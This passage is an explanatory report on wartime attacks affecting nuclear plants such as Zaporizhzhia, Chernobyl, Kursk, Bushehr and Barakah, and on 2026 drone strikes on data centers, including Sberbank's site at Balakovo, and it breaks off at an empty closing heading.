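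In mid-November the plant lost all external power again, APA (2026) reported, and Grossi warned that winter could increase the danger. The 28th loss came at 5:28 a.m. on November 25. Four of the plant's 19 emergency diesel generators started automatically. To save fuel, the operators then stopped two of them, turned off the site's heating and shut down all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors. They kept pumps running only for the spent fuel pools at Units 1 and 6. The water in the plant's cooling systems warmed but stayed within normal limits, and the operators expected to restart pumps from time to time to cool it. The IAEA estimated that with these savings the diesel would last more than ten days, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026).

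The Zaporizhzhia plant received 100 tonnes of diesel on December 1, reportedly its first delivery since March, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026). The diesel that arrived in August presumably wasn't counted because it came from stores nearby. On December 5, a ninth ceasefire let crews repair the Ferosplavna-1 power line, and the plant was back on the grid at 8:22 that evening, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026). The plant's Russian-controlled management confirmed this, according to New Vision's *Russia says power to Ukraine nuclear plant restored after truce* (2026).

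Zaporizhzhia still depends on that one line. Crews finished repairing Dniprovska itself in June, but it could not carry power because a substation 100 km away had been damaged in May. In late November the IAEA was still calling for an agreement to let crews repair this connection. The agency is also working with both sides on further diesel deliveries, which would help in the meantime.

### How the two sides agree on a repair ceasefire

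The IAEA arranges local ceasefires that stop the fighting around damaged equipment for as long as a repair takes. The agency negotiates the place and time with both governments. Soldiers or specialists then clear mines so that repair crews can reach the power line. IAEA monitors on both sides of the front check that everyone keeps to the agreement (World Nuclear News, *Substation damage delaying operation of repaired Zaporizhzhia power line, says IAEA*, 2026).

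The time between a power line's failure and the ceasefire to repair it varies widely. Dniprovska failed on March 24, and its repair ceasefire began on June 5, more than ten weeks later. The repair required work on high pylons across the river, and Grossi called the ceasefire the most challenging of the first six. The ceasefires for Ferosplavna-1 came about 16 days after the line failed in August and 10 days after it failed in November. They probably came faster partly because the plant was using up its diesel, whereas it still had a working line during most of the talks about Dniprovska.

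The June ceasefire nearly failed on its first day, but the repairs went ahead. The IAEA heard that some Russian military personnel were hurt while clearing mines. Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, said Ukrainian drones had attacked the plant that afternoon and injured three engineers, two seriously. Ukraine said it remained committed to the ceasefire, and an investigation began, according to Xinhua's *IAEA chief calls for restraint, adherence to ceasefire near Zaporizhzhia* (2026).

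Both governments have reasons to keep agreeing to ceasefires for repairs. Russia wants to run the plant one day, and Ukraine would probably suffer most from an accident there. In December, Likhachev described Russian operators and Ukrainian specialists as working together on the line, Xinhua reported. But the agreements don't protect a line after it is repaired, and the plant lost all its power again about ten weeks after the September ceasefire.

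### Why long outages have not damaged the fuel

All the fuel at Zaporizhzhia has been cooling for more than four years. Each reactor there produces 3,000 MW of heat at full power, like the one in the previous section's example. By the same formula, a reactor would give off about 0.2 MW of heat four years after shutdown if it had run for one year beforehand, and about 0.5 MW if it had run for three. The formula tends to overestimate the heat from old fuel, so the real amount may well be lower.

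With 0.2 to 0.5 MW of decay heat, a reactor could boil away about 8 to 18 tonnes of water a day, compared with 500 tonnes one day after shutdown. Heating 300 tonnes of water from 30°C to boiling point would first take about five days at 0.2 MW or two days at 0.5 MW. Boiling the water down to the top of the fuel would then take a week or more. This is why the operators could turn off the reactor pumps in November and run them only from time to time. Even in a station blackout, they would probably have at least a week to bring in power or water, although the margin would depend on the water's starting temperature.

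The load on the generators is also small. Energoatom reported that the whole plant was using 11 MW after the September repair, about 0.2 percent of its generating capacity. The plant needs more power in winter to keep pipes and equipment from freezing. The temperature was as low as −7°C while the plant's heating was off, according to *На Запорізькій АЕС запрацювало дев'яте локальне перемир'я для ремонту електромережі* (2026), a Ukrainian news digest from h.ua.

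The plant's survival is therefore weak evidence about how a working reactor would perform. A reactor running at full power when the line failed in August would still have been producing about 13 MW of heat a day later, roughly 30 to 70 times as much as one of Zaporizhzhia's. It would have needed its pumps almost continuously, so the operators could not have saved diesel by turning them off.

### Attacks on staff and the dispute over who is responsible

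Attacks in 2026 increasingly hit workers at the Zaporizhzhia plant. In July, a drone killed the chief engineer and his driver, and Rosatom blamed Ukraine. Grossi called the reported killing an unacceptable attack on the plant and its management, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026). In August, a drone exploded at a bus stop used by staff and contractors, and the plant reported 20 casualties, including one death. On August 25, another drone injured two workers near the cooling pond, and a day later a drone incident occurred in the plant's dry cask storage area.

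On October 29, a drone killed a welder from the Zaporizhzhia plant's repair workshop. Nunes (2026) reported in *Europe’s largest nuclear plant attacked as one dead and chilling warning issued* that a driver had been killed shortly before, after two days of attacks on staff buses that the managers called deliberate. These deaths also matter for nuclear safety, because the plant needs experienced people to ration diesel and run old equipment in unusual ways, and they are hard to replace in an occupied town near the front.

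Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of attacking the Zaporizhzhia plant since the summer of 2022. At the UN Security Council that August, Russia said Ukrainian forces had fired heavy artillery at the plant on August 5 and cluster munitions the next day. Ukraine said Russia had staged the shelling. The Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, studied footage from that summer and concluded, partly from the direction of the craters, that the shells had come from Russian-held areas.

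The IAEA usually confirms damage without saying who caused it. Russia blamed Ukraine for the April 2024 drone attacks on Zaporizhzhia, and Ukraine denied responsibility. In 2026 a drone hit the turbine hall of the plant's Unit 6, and Russia and a Ukrainian military unit gave conflicting accounts. IAEA inspectors confirmed the damage but did not say whose drone it was, according to h.ua. Ukraine argues that Russia puts the plant at risk by using it for military purposes and should withdraw its troops, while Russia rejects a demilitarized zone.

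The location of an attack gives a rough idea of who was behind it. Russia holds Enerhodar and the plant, so a drone attack on workers there is more likely to be Ukrainian. Ukraine holds the north bank, so damage to the power line there is more likely to come from Russian fire. Neither inference is strong in a single case, because drones go astray and each government says the other would stage an attack. Still, the locations of the attacks suggest that each army has probably done some of the harm.

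### Chernobyl under occupation

Russian troops took Chernobyl on February 24, 2022, the first day of the invasion. The site still holds the wreck of Unit 4 and more than 20,000 used fuel assemblies from the other reactors. Military vehicles stirred up contaminated soil, and radiation readings rose briefly. About 100 workers and 200 guards were on duty when the troops arrived. The workers could not go home until a partial shift change on March 20, and until then they slept at the site and worked under armed guard.

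On March 9, Chernobyl lost all off-site power and depended on emergency diesel generators for several days until engineers repaired the connection. The IAEA judged that this posed no immediate danger. The fuel had been cooling for more than 20 years, so the water in the spent fuel pool could absorb its heat without pumps. But the outage made conditions worse for the exhausted staff, who had to keep the generators running and lost much of their contact with the outside.

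The Russians withdrew from Chernobyl on March 31. They had dug trenches in contaminated ground nearby, which led to reports of soldiers with radiation sickness. Those reports are doubtful, because in April the IAEA measured a dose rate in the trenches that would add up to about 6.5 millisieverts over a year, about a third of the usual annual limit for radiation workers. Soldiers who breathed in dust while digging could have received a higher dose, but probably not enough to make them ill within weeks.

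### The drone strike on the New Safe Confinement

After the 1986 explosion, workers hurriedly covered Unit 4 with a concrete and steel shell, the sarcophagus. The shell was never meant to last and became unstable. In 2016, engineers slid a steel arch, the New Safe Confinement, over it. The arch cost about €1.5 billion and was designed to last 100 years. It keeps radioactive dust in and rain out, and it contains cranes for taking apart the sarcophagus and the wreck inside. Dry air between its inner and outer skins protects the steel frame from rust.

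At 1:50 a.m. on February 14, 2025, a drone with an explosive warhead hit the arch over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor and broke through both skins. Nobody was hurt, and radiation outside did not rise. Ukraine said the drone was Russian. Russia denied this and suggested that Ukraine had made the accusation to disrupt peace talks. The insulation inside the arch caught fire, and firefighters were still putting out smoldering patches two weeks later, according to the IAEA's *DG Updates*. They had to cut many small openings in the outer skin to reach the patches, which added to the damage.

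In December 2025, the IAEA reported that the arch had lost its main safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material, although its load-bearing structure and monitoring systems were intact, according to h.ua's *ЄБРР потрібує понад 500 млн євро для відновлення конфайнменту ЧАЕС* (2026). The strike also damaged the cranes, ventilation and electrical systems, so work on dismantling the sarcophagus can't go ahead as planned. The hole hasn't caused a release because the sarcophagus still covers the wrecked reactor. The danger would grow if the sarcophagus collapsed, because the dust it raised could escape through the damaged arch.

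Chernobyl has also lost power because of damage elsewhere. On October 1, 2025, a Russian strike on a substation at Slavutych, the town where many of the site's workers live, cut electricity to the arch for several hours. The strike affected Chernobyl even though no reactor there had worked for 25 years, but the age of the fuel again kept the danger low.

Temporary repairs have begun, but the full repair will be slow. Preliminary assessments put its cost at €500 million or more, according to the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD, 2026), which manages the international repair fund. A drone of the type that hit the arch costs perhaps tens of thousands of euros. In April 2026, Ukraine and the bank agreed on €30 million for the first stage. In October, the G7 countries promised €260 million, about half of what the work needs (Mukhina, 2026, *G7 pledges 260 million euros to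 repair Chornobyl's shield*).

The EBRD (2026) announced that 14 countries and international organizations pledged a total of €303 million at a conference in Paris on November 9. This total apparently includes most or all of the G7 money, so a gap of about €200 million remains. Greece, Moldova and the Netherlands said they would announce pledges in the coming months. The final cost could still rise, because engineers have not finished the detailed design.

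The bank plans to start the main repairs in 2028 and expects them to take about two years, h.ua reported, which would only just meet the 2030 deadline. Damp air now reaches parts of the structure that the dry air used to protect, and if the frame corrodes, the arch will be harder and more expensive to save. The war also still threatens the site. In a single update in late November 2026, the IAEA listed 91 drone alerts at Chernobyl, with drones flying within 100 meters of the store where Ukraine keeps used fuel from its other nuclear plants, according to World Nuclear News.

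## How have working reactors fared under attack?

Since 2022, attacks have cut off-site power to working nuclear plants in Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates, damaged equipment at Russia's Kursk plant and destroyed a building 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor in Iran. None of these attacks caused a radiation release. They are a better guide than the attacks on Zaporizhzhia to how an attack would affect a plant that supplies a data center, because a plant that is selling power, unlike Zaporizhzhia, has hot fuel in its reactors.

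### Earlier attacks on nuclear sites

The first airstrikes on reactors hit unfinished ones. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq had loaded it with fuel. Iranian aircraft had slightly damaged it the year before. Between 1984 and 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, Iraq repeatedly bombed the Bushehr power plant on Iran's Gulf coast, which a West German company had stopped building in 1979. Neither reactor had run, so neither contained the radioactive material that makes a reactor accident dangerous.

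In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Iranian sites that enrich uranium, which means raising the share of atoms that split most easily. An enrichment plant has no chain reaction and no significant decay heat, so it can't melt down if it loses power. Its uranium is far less radioactive than used reactor fuel. The main danger to people nearby is chemical, because the uranium compound in the machines forms a toxic gas in damp air.

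The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* (2026) lists heavy damage at Natanz and Esfahan but none at Fordow. The Fordow entry is doubtful, because the bombs left craters above its underground halls and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said at the time that he expected very significant damage. The IAEA reported no rise in radiation outside the sites. Its main worry has been 440 kg of highly enriched uranium that inspectors have not been able to check since the attacks (IAEA, 2026).

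### Ukraine's grid failures in November 2022

On November 15, 2022, Russian missiles cut a working Ukrainian nuclear plant off from the grid without hitting the plant. Khmelnytskyy, in western Ukraine, lost all four of its in-service power lines over two and a half hours as missiles struck the country's energy system, and both of its reactors shut down. From 6:35 p.m. the plant depended on emergency diesel generators. Two backup lines came back at 3:45 the next morning, more than nine hours later, but one failed again for several hours, according to the IAEA's *Update 127* (2022). Rivne, another plant in the west, lost one of its main lines the same afternoon, and one of its four reactors disconnected automatically.

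The generators at Khmelnytskyy had to power cooling for reactors that were producing much more heat than those at Zaporizhzhia do today. The reactors at both plants are the same type. Assuming a year of operation beforehand, the decay heat formula gives about 17 MW for each Khmelnytskyy reactor when the backup lines returned, roughly 35 to 85 times what a Zaporizhzhia reactor gives off now.

In a larger failure on November 23, 2022, falling grid frequency triggered protection systems that disconnected every reactor at the Rivne, Khmelnytskyy and South Ukraine plants, Ukraine's nuclear company, Energoatom, said, according to the IAEA's *Update 131* (2022). Ukraine's grid runs at 50 cycles a second when supply matches demand. If attacks knock out power stations faster than grid operators can disconnect customers, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. The pumps that cool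 a running reactor also slow down, so protection systems disconnect the reactor before the cooling gets too weak. Zaporizhzhia, which had already stopped generating, lost its off-site power the same afternoon.

Energoatom first described the units at the three working plants as operating "without generation into the power system," which could mean that some reactors were still running to power their own equipment. Ukraine later told the IAEA that all three plants had been shut down and relying on diesel generators, according to the IAEA's *Update 132* (2022). The later account is probably more reliable because Ukraine gave it to the agency directly, after the first hours of confusion. Grossi called the event a "complete and simultaneous loss of off-site power" and said it had never happened to all of Ukraine's plants before.

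All three working plants were generating again by November 25, according to the IAEA's *Update 133* (2022). Energoatom could reconnect the reactors only when the grid was ready to take their output, but the grid also depended on the reactors, which normally supply about half of Ukraine's electricity. This mutual dependence makes a national grid failure harder to fix than a broken line at one plant. A national failure also leaves several plants drawing on the country's diesel at once.

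Operators have since started to prepare for such attacks. The IAEA reported that in November 2024, for the second time in less than two weeks, they lowered the output of all nine reactors at the three plants during air raid alarms. One reactor at Rivne disconnected from the grid, and Khmelnytskyy lost two power lines, but all three sites kept their off-site power. Khmelnytskyy and Rivne cut their output again when a later attack affected several substations, according to the IAEA's *Update 334*. Lower output reduces the strain that a sudden disconnection puts on a reactor, but it leaves the country with less electricity during an attack.

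### Drones at Kursk

The Kursk plant in western Russia is about 60 km from the Ukrainian border. Its older reactors are RBMKs, the type that exploded at Chernobyl. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Drone strike sparks fire at Kursk NPP*, they lack the strong containment of newer Russian designs. A direct hit on one could therefore be much more serious than a similar hit at Khmelnytskyy.

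The incidents so far have been minor. On August 22, 2024, two weeks after Ukrainian troops entered the region, Russia told the IAEA that it had stopped a drone early that morning and found its remains about 100 meters from the plant's spent fuel storage. Grossi visited the plant the following week.

On August 24, 2025, a drone damaged an auxiliary transformer, which feeds electricity to a plant's own equipment, and started a fire at a Russian nuclear plant. Operators reduced the output of Unit 3, the only reactor running at the time. According to S&P Global, this was the first time Rosatom had confirmed that a drone attack affected the operation of a Russian reactor. Russia's Foreign Ministry warned that the attack could have led to a large disaster in Europe. That overstates the danger of a transformer fire that local crews put out quickly and that did not stop the reactor, though the warning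 would be fair for a hit on an RBMK reactor building.

A drone hit the cooling tower of a working reactor at Russia's Kursk nuclear plant on September 17, 2026. Rosatom reported "minor damage" and said that the plant's No. 1 reactor was still running at full power, according to The Straits Times' *Drone hit cooling tower on Thursday at Russian Kursk nuclear plant* (2026). The old Unit 1 closed in 2021, so this was presumably the first of the new VVER reactors that Russia is building there. If so, it has a full containment. A large cooling tower mainly gets rid of waste heat from the turbine, so serious damage to one could force a reactor to stop generating electricity without putting the fuel in immediate danger.

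Most of what the IAEA published about the incidents at Kursk came from Russia. The agency could not independently confirm the transformer fire in 2025, although its own monitoring showed normal radiation near the plant. Outsiders therefore have less reason to trust damage reports from Kursk than those from Zaporizhzhia, where the IAEA keeps a permanent team.

### Strikes near Bushehr

Russia finished Bushehr's first reactor decades after the Iraqi raids, and it joined the grid in 2011. The 915 MW VVER is Iran's only working power reactor, and Rosatom is building two more beside it. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on February 28, 2026, and over the next five weeks Iran reported four incidents at or near the plant.

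| Date | What Iran, Russia or the IAEA reported |
|---|---|
| March 17 | A projectile destroyed a structure 350 meters from the reactor |
| March 24 | A projectile landed inside the site without causing damage |
| Late March | A third projectile hit the premises without causing damage |
| April 4 | A fragment killed a member of the security staff, and a building suffered blast damage |

The IAEA confirmed the first strike, which hit 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor in March (World Nuclear News, *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*). On April 6 it also confirmed from satellite images that one of the recent strikes had landed 75 meters from the edge of the site, and said that the plant itself was undamaged (Tanna, 2026, *IAEA confirms impact of recent strikes near Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant*). That impact was not necessarily closer to the reactor than the one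 in March, because the 75 meters are measured from the perimeter. A data center with behind-the-meter supply could easily stand 350 meters from a reactor.

Iran's nuclear organization blamed the United States and Israel for the attacks, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The IAEA did not say what the first projectile was. Four incidents in 18 days left the reactor untouched, which suggests nobody was trying to destroy it. But near misses can still be dangerous. Alexey Likhachev, the head of Rosatom, said the second projectile had landed in an area that matters for the plant's safety. After the fourth incident, Grossi warned that auxiliary buildings may contain vital safety equipment, according to UN News' *UN nuclear agency chief ‘deeply concerned’ by reports of latest attack*.

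The attacks also drove away many of the Russian specialists. Rosatom had evacuated about 250 employees and relatives by mid-March, leaving about 480 people at the site. Another 163 left by road for Armenia the day after the second strike, and Likhachev planned to keep only a few dozen at the plant. The American Nuclear Society said the IAEA had not confirmed reports of an evacuation, but Likhachev's own figures leave little doubt that it happened. Most of these people were probably building the new reactors, and Iran said the working one was fully operational, but the plant would have had fewer experts to call on in an emergency. The IAEA carried out a routine inspection at Bushehr around the beginning of June, its first in Iran since February.

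### The drone strike on Barakah

Barakah, a four-reactor plant that may one day help power Abu Dhabi's AI campus, supplies about a quarter of the electricity in the United Arab Emirates. Iran and its allies attacked energy sites in the Gulf from the start of the war, and in March Iranian state-run media listed Barakah among possible targets (Brezar, 2026, *UAE says mystery drones targeting nuclear plant came from Iraq*). The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April, but some attacks continued.

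On the morning of May 17, 2026, three drones flew toward the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates. Air defenses stopped two. The third hit an electrical generator outside the plant's inner perimeter and started a fire but injured nobody, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern after drone strike close to Barakah nuclear power plant*. Unit 3 lost off-site power and relied on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026). Off-site power returned the next day.

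Officials disagreed at first about how much the attack had affected the reactor. On the day of the strike, the Emirati nuclear regulator said that "all units are operating as normal" (Gambrell and Magdy, 2026, *Drone attack starts fire at UAE nuclear power plant*). Grossi visited two weeks later and said that the loss of external power had shut one reactor down (The National, 2026, *UN's nuclear chief tells of extreme gravity of Barakah power plant attack*). His account is more convincing because he had spoken to the staff on shift and the IAEA had reported on May 17 that Unit 3 was on diesel power. The regulator may have meant only that the safety systems were working.

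Each Barakah reactor makes about 4,000 MW of heat at full power. By the formula, a reactor that had run for a year would still give off about 18 MW one day after shutdown, enough to boil away nearly 700 tonnes of water over the next 24 hours. The plant therefore needed its diesel generators, which ran without any reported failure. Grossi called the attack a "test of fire" that the plant had passed "with flying colours."

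The United Nations' *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates*, a press summary of the Security Council's meeting two days after the strike, overstates how close the strike came to causing an accident. Grossi told the Council that a direct hit or the loss of the plant's power lines might, in the worst case, require people up to several hundred kilometers away to shelter or evacuate, according to UN Web TV's *Rafael Mariano Grossi (IAEA) on the situation in the Middle East*. He did not say that this had nearly happened. In June he said that there was "never any radiological emergency whatsoever," as quoted in Gulf News' *Barakah incident underscores need to shield peaceful nuclear sites under global law* (2026). His June statement fits the facts better than the press summary does, because the first line of backup worked and the plant still had others. But the strike removed one layer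 of protection, and Grossi told the IAEA's board that it had seriously compromised nuclear safety.

Repairs took much longer than restoring power. Grossi expected them to take weeks and said that an external power line also needed maintenance, according to Arab News' *IAEA says it is offering technical support to UAE after attack* (2026). In October, a six-person IAEA team spent eight days reviewing the response at the government's request. The team found that staff had acted effectively and restored off-site power quickly, and it recommended better emergency planning, more resilient infrastructure, and closer coordination between those responsible for safety and for security, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026).

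### Who attacked Barakah?

On the day of the attack, the Emirates blamed nobody and said only that the drones had crossed its western border. Two days later, its defense ministry said "technical tracking and monitoring" had confirmed that all three came from Iraq, according to Dawn's *UAE intercepts 6 drones in past 48 hours, defence ministry says* (2026). In its statement, the ministry did not include the tracking data or name the group responsible.

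Suspicion fell on the Iranian-backed militias in Iraq, which had claimed hundreds of attacks since the war began. The Iranian target list also points toward Iran and its allies. But nobody claimed responsibility, and Iraq's government condemned the strike and set up a committee to investigate it, according to The National's *Iraq investigating Barakah drone attack after call from UAE* (2026). At the Security Council, the United States blamed Iran, acting directly or through its proxies. Even if the drones took off from Iraq, that alone would not show who launched them or whether Iran gave the order.

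Grossi said there was "a presumption" about who was responsible but that the IAEA needed "tangible proof." The Arms Control Association reported that nobody had independently verified responsibility. The UN press summary refers to "Iranian drones," which goes further than Grossi's speech.

Grossi was more confident that the attack was deliberate. He called it a "very carefully targeted operation" and said that the attackers "knew exactly what they were doing." The drone hit equipment that helps power the plant's safety functions, which supports his view. So does the Emirati defense ministry's statement, reported by Arab News, that all three drones were targeting the plant.

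### Was Barakah the first working reactor to lose off-site power?

Working commercial reactors in Ukraine lost off-site power because of military attacks in 2022, so the Arms Control Association's description of Barakah as "the first known case" of this is wrong as written. Khmelnytskyy had two working reactors on the afternoon of November 15, 2022, and by that evening missile attacks had cut the plant's last connection to the grid. Eight days later, attacks on the grid left all three of Ukraine's working plants on diesel generators.

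Part of the claim might be true if read strictly. Khmelnytskyy's reactors shut down while its lines were failing, so they may no longer have been running when the last line failed, whereas at Barakah the loss of power caused the shutdown. The order matters little for safety, because a reactor that has just shut down needs nearly as much cooling either way. The distinction also may not apply to November 23, when the drop in the grid's frequency disconnected every unit that was still generating.

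The attack on Barakah seems to be the first in which a weapon hit equipment at a nuclear plant and cut off outside power to a running reactor there. The nearest precedent is the shelling of Zaporizhzhia on August 5, 2022, which shut down a running reactor but left the plant connected to the grid.

### How the incidents compare

These power losses were short. Khmelnytskyy spent about nine hours on diesel on November 15, Barakah's Unit 3 about a day, and the Ukrainian plants at most two days after November 23. Crews could make repairs quickly because there was no ground fighting around these plants. Zaporizhzhia has depended on generators for as long as 30 days, but its fuel had been cooling for years. No reactor that was running when an attack began has yet gone weeks without the grid, so backup generators and diesel deliveries remain untested in the situation that would strain them most.

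| Date | Site | What happened | Effect on safety systems | Radiation release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Osirak, Iraq | Israel destroyed an unfueled research reactor | None in use | None |
| 1984–88 | Bushehr, Iran | Iraq bombed an unfinished power plant | None in use | None |
| November 15, 2022 | Khmelnytskyy, Ukraine | All power lines failed and two reactors shut down | More than nine hours on diesel generators | None reported |
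| November 23, 2022 | Khmelnytskyy, Rivne and South Ukraine | Grid frequency fell and every unit disconnected | Diesel generators at all three plants | None reported |
| August 22, 2024 | Kursk, Russia | Drone remains landed about 100 m from spent fuel storage | None reported | None reported |
| June 2025 | Natanz, Esfahan and Fordow, Iran | Strikes damaged enrichment and other uranium facilities | No power reactor involved | No rise reported outside the sites |
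| August 24, 2025 | Kursk, Russia | A drone damaged a transformer | Unit 3 kept running at lower output | None; radiation normal |
| March–April 2026 | Bushehr, Iran | Four incidents, one death and one structure destroyed | No damage to the reactor, but fewer Russian specialists on site | None; radiation normal |
| May 17, 2026 | Barakah, UAE | A drone set a generator on fire | Unit 3 on diesel generators for about 24 hours | None; radiation normal |
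| September 17, 2026 | Kursk, Russia | A drone hit a cooling tower | None reported; the reactor stayed at full power | None; radiation normal |

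## Has a data center beside a nuclear plant been attacked?

At least one data center that draws on a nearby nuclear plant has been attacked. On October 14, 2026, Ukrainian drones hit the data center that Sberbank is building in Balakovo, where the nuclear plant has four VVER-1000 reactors. Nobody reported damage to the plant. The data center is near the reactors but not on the same site, so the case is a better guide to attacks near a nuclear plant than to attacks on a campus beside the reactors, like Amazon's at Susquehanna.

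### The 2026 attacks on data centers

Data centers became regular targets in two wars in 2026. In early March, in the first days of the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to Amazon. By October, *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) had described the attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war.

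Russia has regularly attacked data centers in Kyiv since September 23, according to h.ua's *Українські дрони вночі 14 жовтня вдарили по дата-центру «Сбербанку» в Балаково* (2026). The attacks completely disabled one, Parkovyi, and damaged at least two others. Forbes Ukraine estimated that they disrupted internet connections for about 100,000 households in and around the city. Ukraine says its own strikes on Russian data centers are a response to these attacks.

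Those strikes began with three data centers owned by Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and develops AI models. On October 8, drones set fire to its data center at Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, forcing the company to stop operations there. Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains its models, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). Many companies rent computing from Yandex, so users had trouble opening the websites of Russian Railways, the classifieds service Avito and several news outlets.

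The next day drones hit Yandex's Kaluga data center, which the company had called its most powerful in Russia. Yandex said the strike had "completely disabled" several modules and that it could not yet say when equipment would work again, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). A third strike followed in the Vladimir region on October 11.

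The three sites housed all of Yandex's working supercomputers, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story. By October 14, Yandex had not said whether the strikes had damaged the supercomputers. If they were damaged, replacing their chips could take a long time. Yandex has said they use Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 model, and sanctions force Russian buyers to import such hardware through intermediaries at high cost. Losing an AI chip is therefore a bigger loss for Russia than for a country that can order another, which gives Ukraine more reason to attack Russian compute.

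Zelenskyy confirmed the Sasovo strike and said the attacks on Yandex were helping to reduce bot activity on social media, h.ua reported.

### What Sberbank was building

Sberbank, Yandex's main Russian rival in AI and the developer of the GigaChat model, planned about 120,000 servers and up to 82 MW of power at Balakovo. Yandex's Kaluga site is designed for 63 MW, and the data center near the Kalinin nuclear plant for about 48 MW. These figures support press descriptions of Balakovo as Russia's largest data center, at least as planned. It is small by American standards, with about a twelfth of the capacity planned for Amazon's campus at Susquehanna.

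Most of the site was probably not meant for AI. DatacenterDynamics' *Sberbank to build data center in Balakovo, Russia* described seven modules of 500 racks each, with 12 to 15 kilowatts (kW) per rack. That comes to between 42 and 52 MW of computing. Most of the site's remaining power was presumably for cooling and spare capacity. Racks full of the newest AI chips can draw more than 100 kW each, so the design suits ordinary banking and cloud services better. Sberbank also planned to host GosTech, the federal government's cloud platform, there.

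But AI was an important part of the data center. Russia's state news agency reported in 2024 that the center would house the country's biggest supercomputer, due to start work in 2027. Whoever chose the target could have wanted to hit Russian AI, a bank, the government's digital services or all three.

### The night of October 14

The governor of the Saratov region, Roman Busargin, warned of drones at about 1 a.m. and reported some three hours later that one person had died and several apartment buildings were damaged, according to Vesti's *Что известно об атаке на ЦОД "Сбера" в Балаково* (2026). Residents told Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, that the raid began at about 2 a.m. and lasted all night, with explosions in one of the city's large residential districts. The person who died was a woman. The city closed its schools and kindergartens, and officials moved people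 out of the damaged buildings until inspectors could check them, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported.

According to The Insider, photos suggest that the drones damaged the data center's building and a hangar of unknown purpose about 200 meters away. Sberbank confirmed the attack but did not describe the damage. The state broadcaster Vesti called it an attempted attack, which is hard to reconcile with the photos.

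NV's *Ukrainian drones strike Sberbank mega data center in Saratov Oblast* (2026) reported that satellites also recorded fires at the data center's location. This is weaker evidence than the photos, because such satellites detect any heat and the surrounding industrial zone also contains a steel mill.

Fire Point, a private Ukrainian drone and missile maker, claimed the strike in a mocking post that told Sberbank to "take the baton" from Yandex. Arms makers don't usually announce attacks before the armed forces do, but the post makes it very likely that Ukraine meant to hit the data center rather than another target.

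The data center was probably not the only target in the city. Exilenova+, a Ukrainian channel that tracks strikes using public images, reported hits on energy facilities and possibly on the steel mill, which makes more than a million tonnes of rolled metal a year. A video from the night shows a bright flash, then several nearby houses losing power. The Insider took this as a sign that drones might also have hit a local electricity distribution facility.

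Balakovo was also a small part of a larger operation. Russia's Defense Ministry said its forces had intercepted 902 drones over several regions that night, and the mayor of Moscow said 493 were heading toward the capital. Both figures come from Russian officials, who have an interest in showing that air defenses work, but it is unlikely that anyone planned a raid of this size around one building.

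### How close the data center is to the reactors

CNews, a Russian technology news site, wrote that the nuclear plant was not far from the data center, and KSL described the two as close, but neither gave the distance.

The nuclear plant and the data center are probably several kilometers apart, and perhaps 10 or more, because the plant is outside the city, about 10 km northeast of the center, and the data center is in one of the city's industrial zones. An apartment building damaged that night was 3 km from "the Balakovo power station," but this was the thermal plant that heats the city, not the nuclear plant.

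The data center and the nuclear plant are both in Balakovo, but they are not co-located by the standards of the Pennsylvania deals. Their arrangement is closer to the common one, in which a data center and a nuclear plant share only the grid.

KSL reported that the data center uses the nuclear plant as an energy source. That could mean supply over the public grid, which the project's 2020 memorandum suggests. The nuclear plant is by far the largest power station nearby, so it would supply much of the electricity on the local lines whether or not Sberbank had a contract. At its full 82 MW, the data center would use about 2 percent of the plant's 4,000 MW.

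### Was the data center already running?

Reports disagreed about whether drones had hit a working data center or a building site.

| Source | State of the site | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| The Insider | Under construction | First quarter of 2027 |
| Data Center Map | Under construction, in three stages | 2027 |
| NV | Under construction, with several server halls working | Not given |
| h.ua | Under construction, partly in use | 2030 |
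| KSL | Supercomputer not yet in operation | Supercomputer due in 2027 |

These accounts are mostly consistent. *Sberbank MegaData Center Balakovo*, an entry in the Data Center Map industry directory, describes a project in three stages, so the different completion dates may refer to different stages. Companies often start using the first halls of a large data center while builders finish the rest. Most of the site was probably unfinished, with perhaps a few halls in service and the supercomputer still to come.

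The claim that some halls were working is the least certain part. NV and h.ua both reported it, but h.ua compiles other outlets' reports and lists NV among its sources for this story, so the two probably count as one source. Neither said where the information came from.

Sberbank's statement does not resolve the question. The bank said that all its systems and services were operating normally, which would be true if the building was empty or if other data centers had taken over its work. Some Russian commentators took the lack of disruption as proof that Sberbank protects its sites better than Yandex does. They may be right about its defenses in general, but an unfinished data center has few customers whose service could be disrupted. Sberbank's most advanced working supercomputer is in Moscow.

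Ukraine's gain was also limited because the building was unfinished. Damage to it may delay Russian AI but does not stop any model already running. The Insider considered it unclear whether the strike would delay the opening.

### What officials said about the nuclear plant

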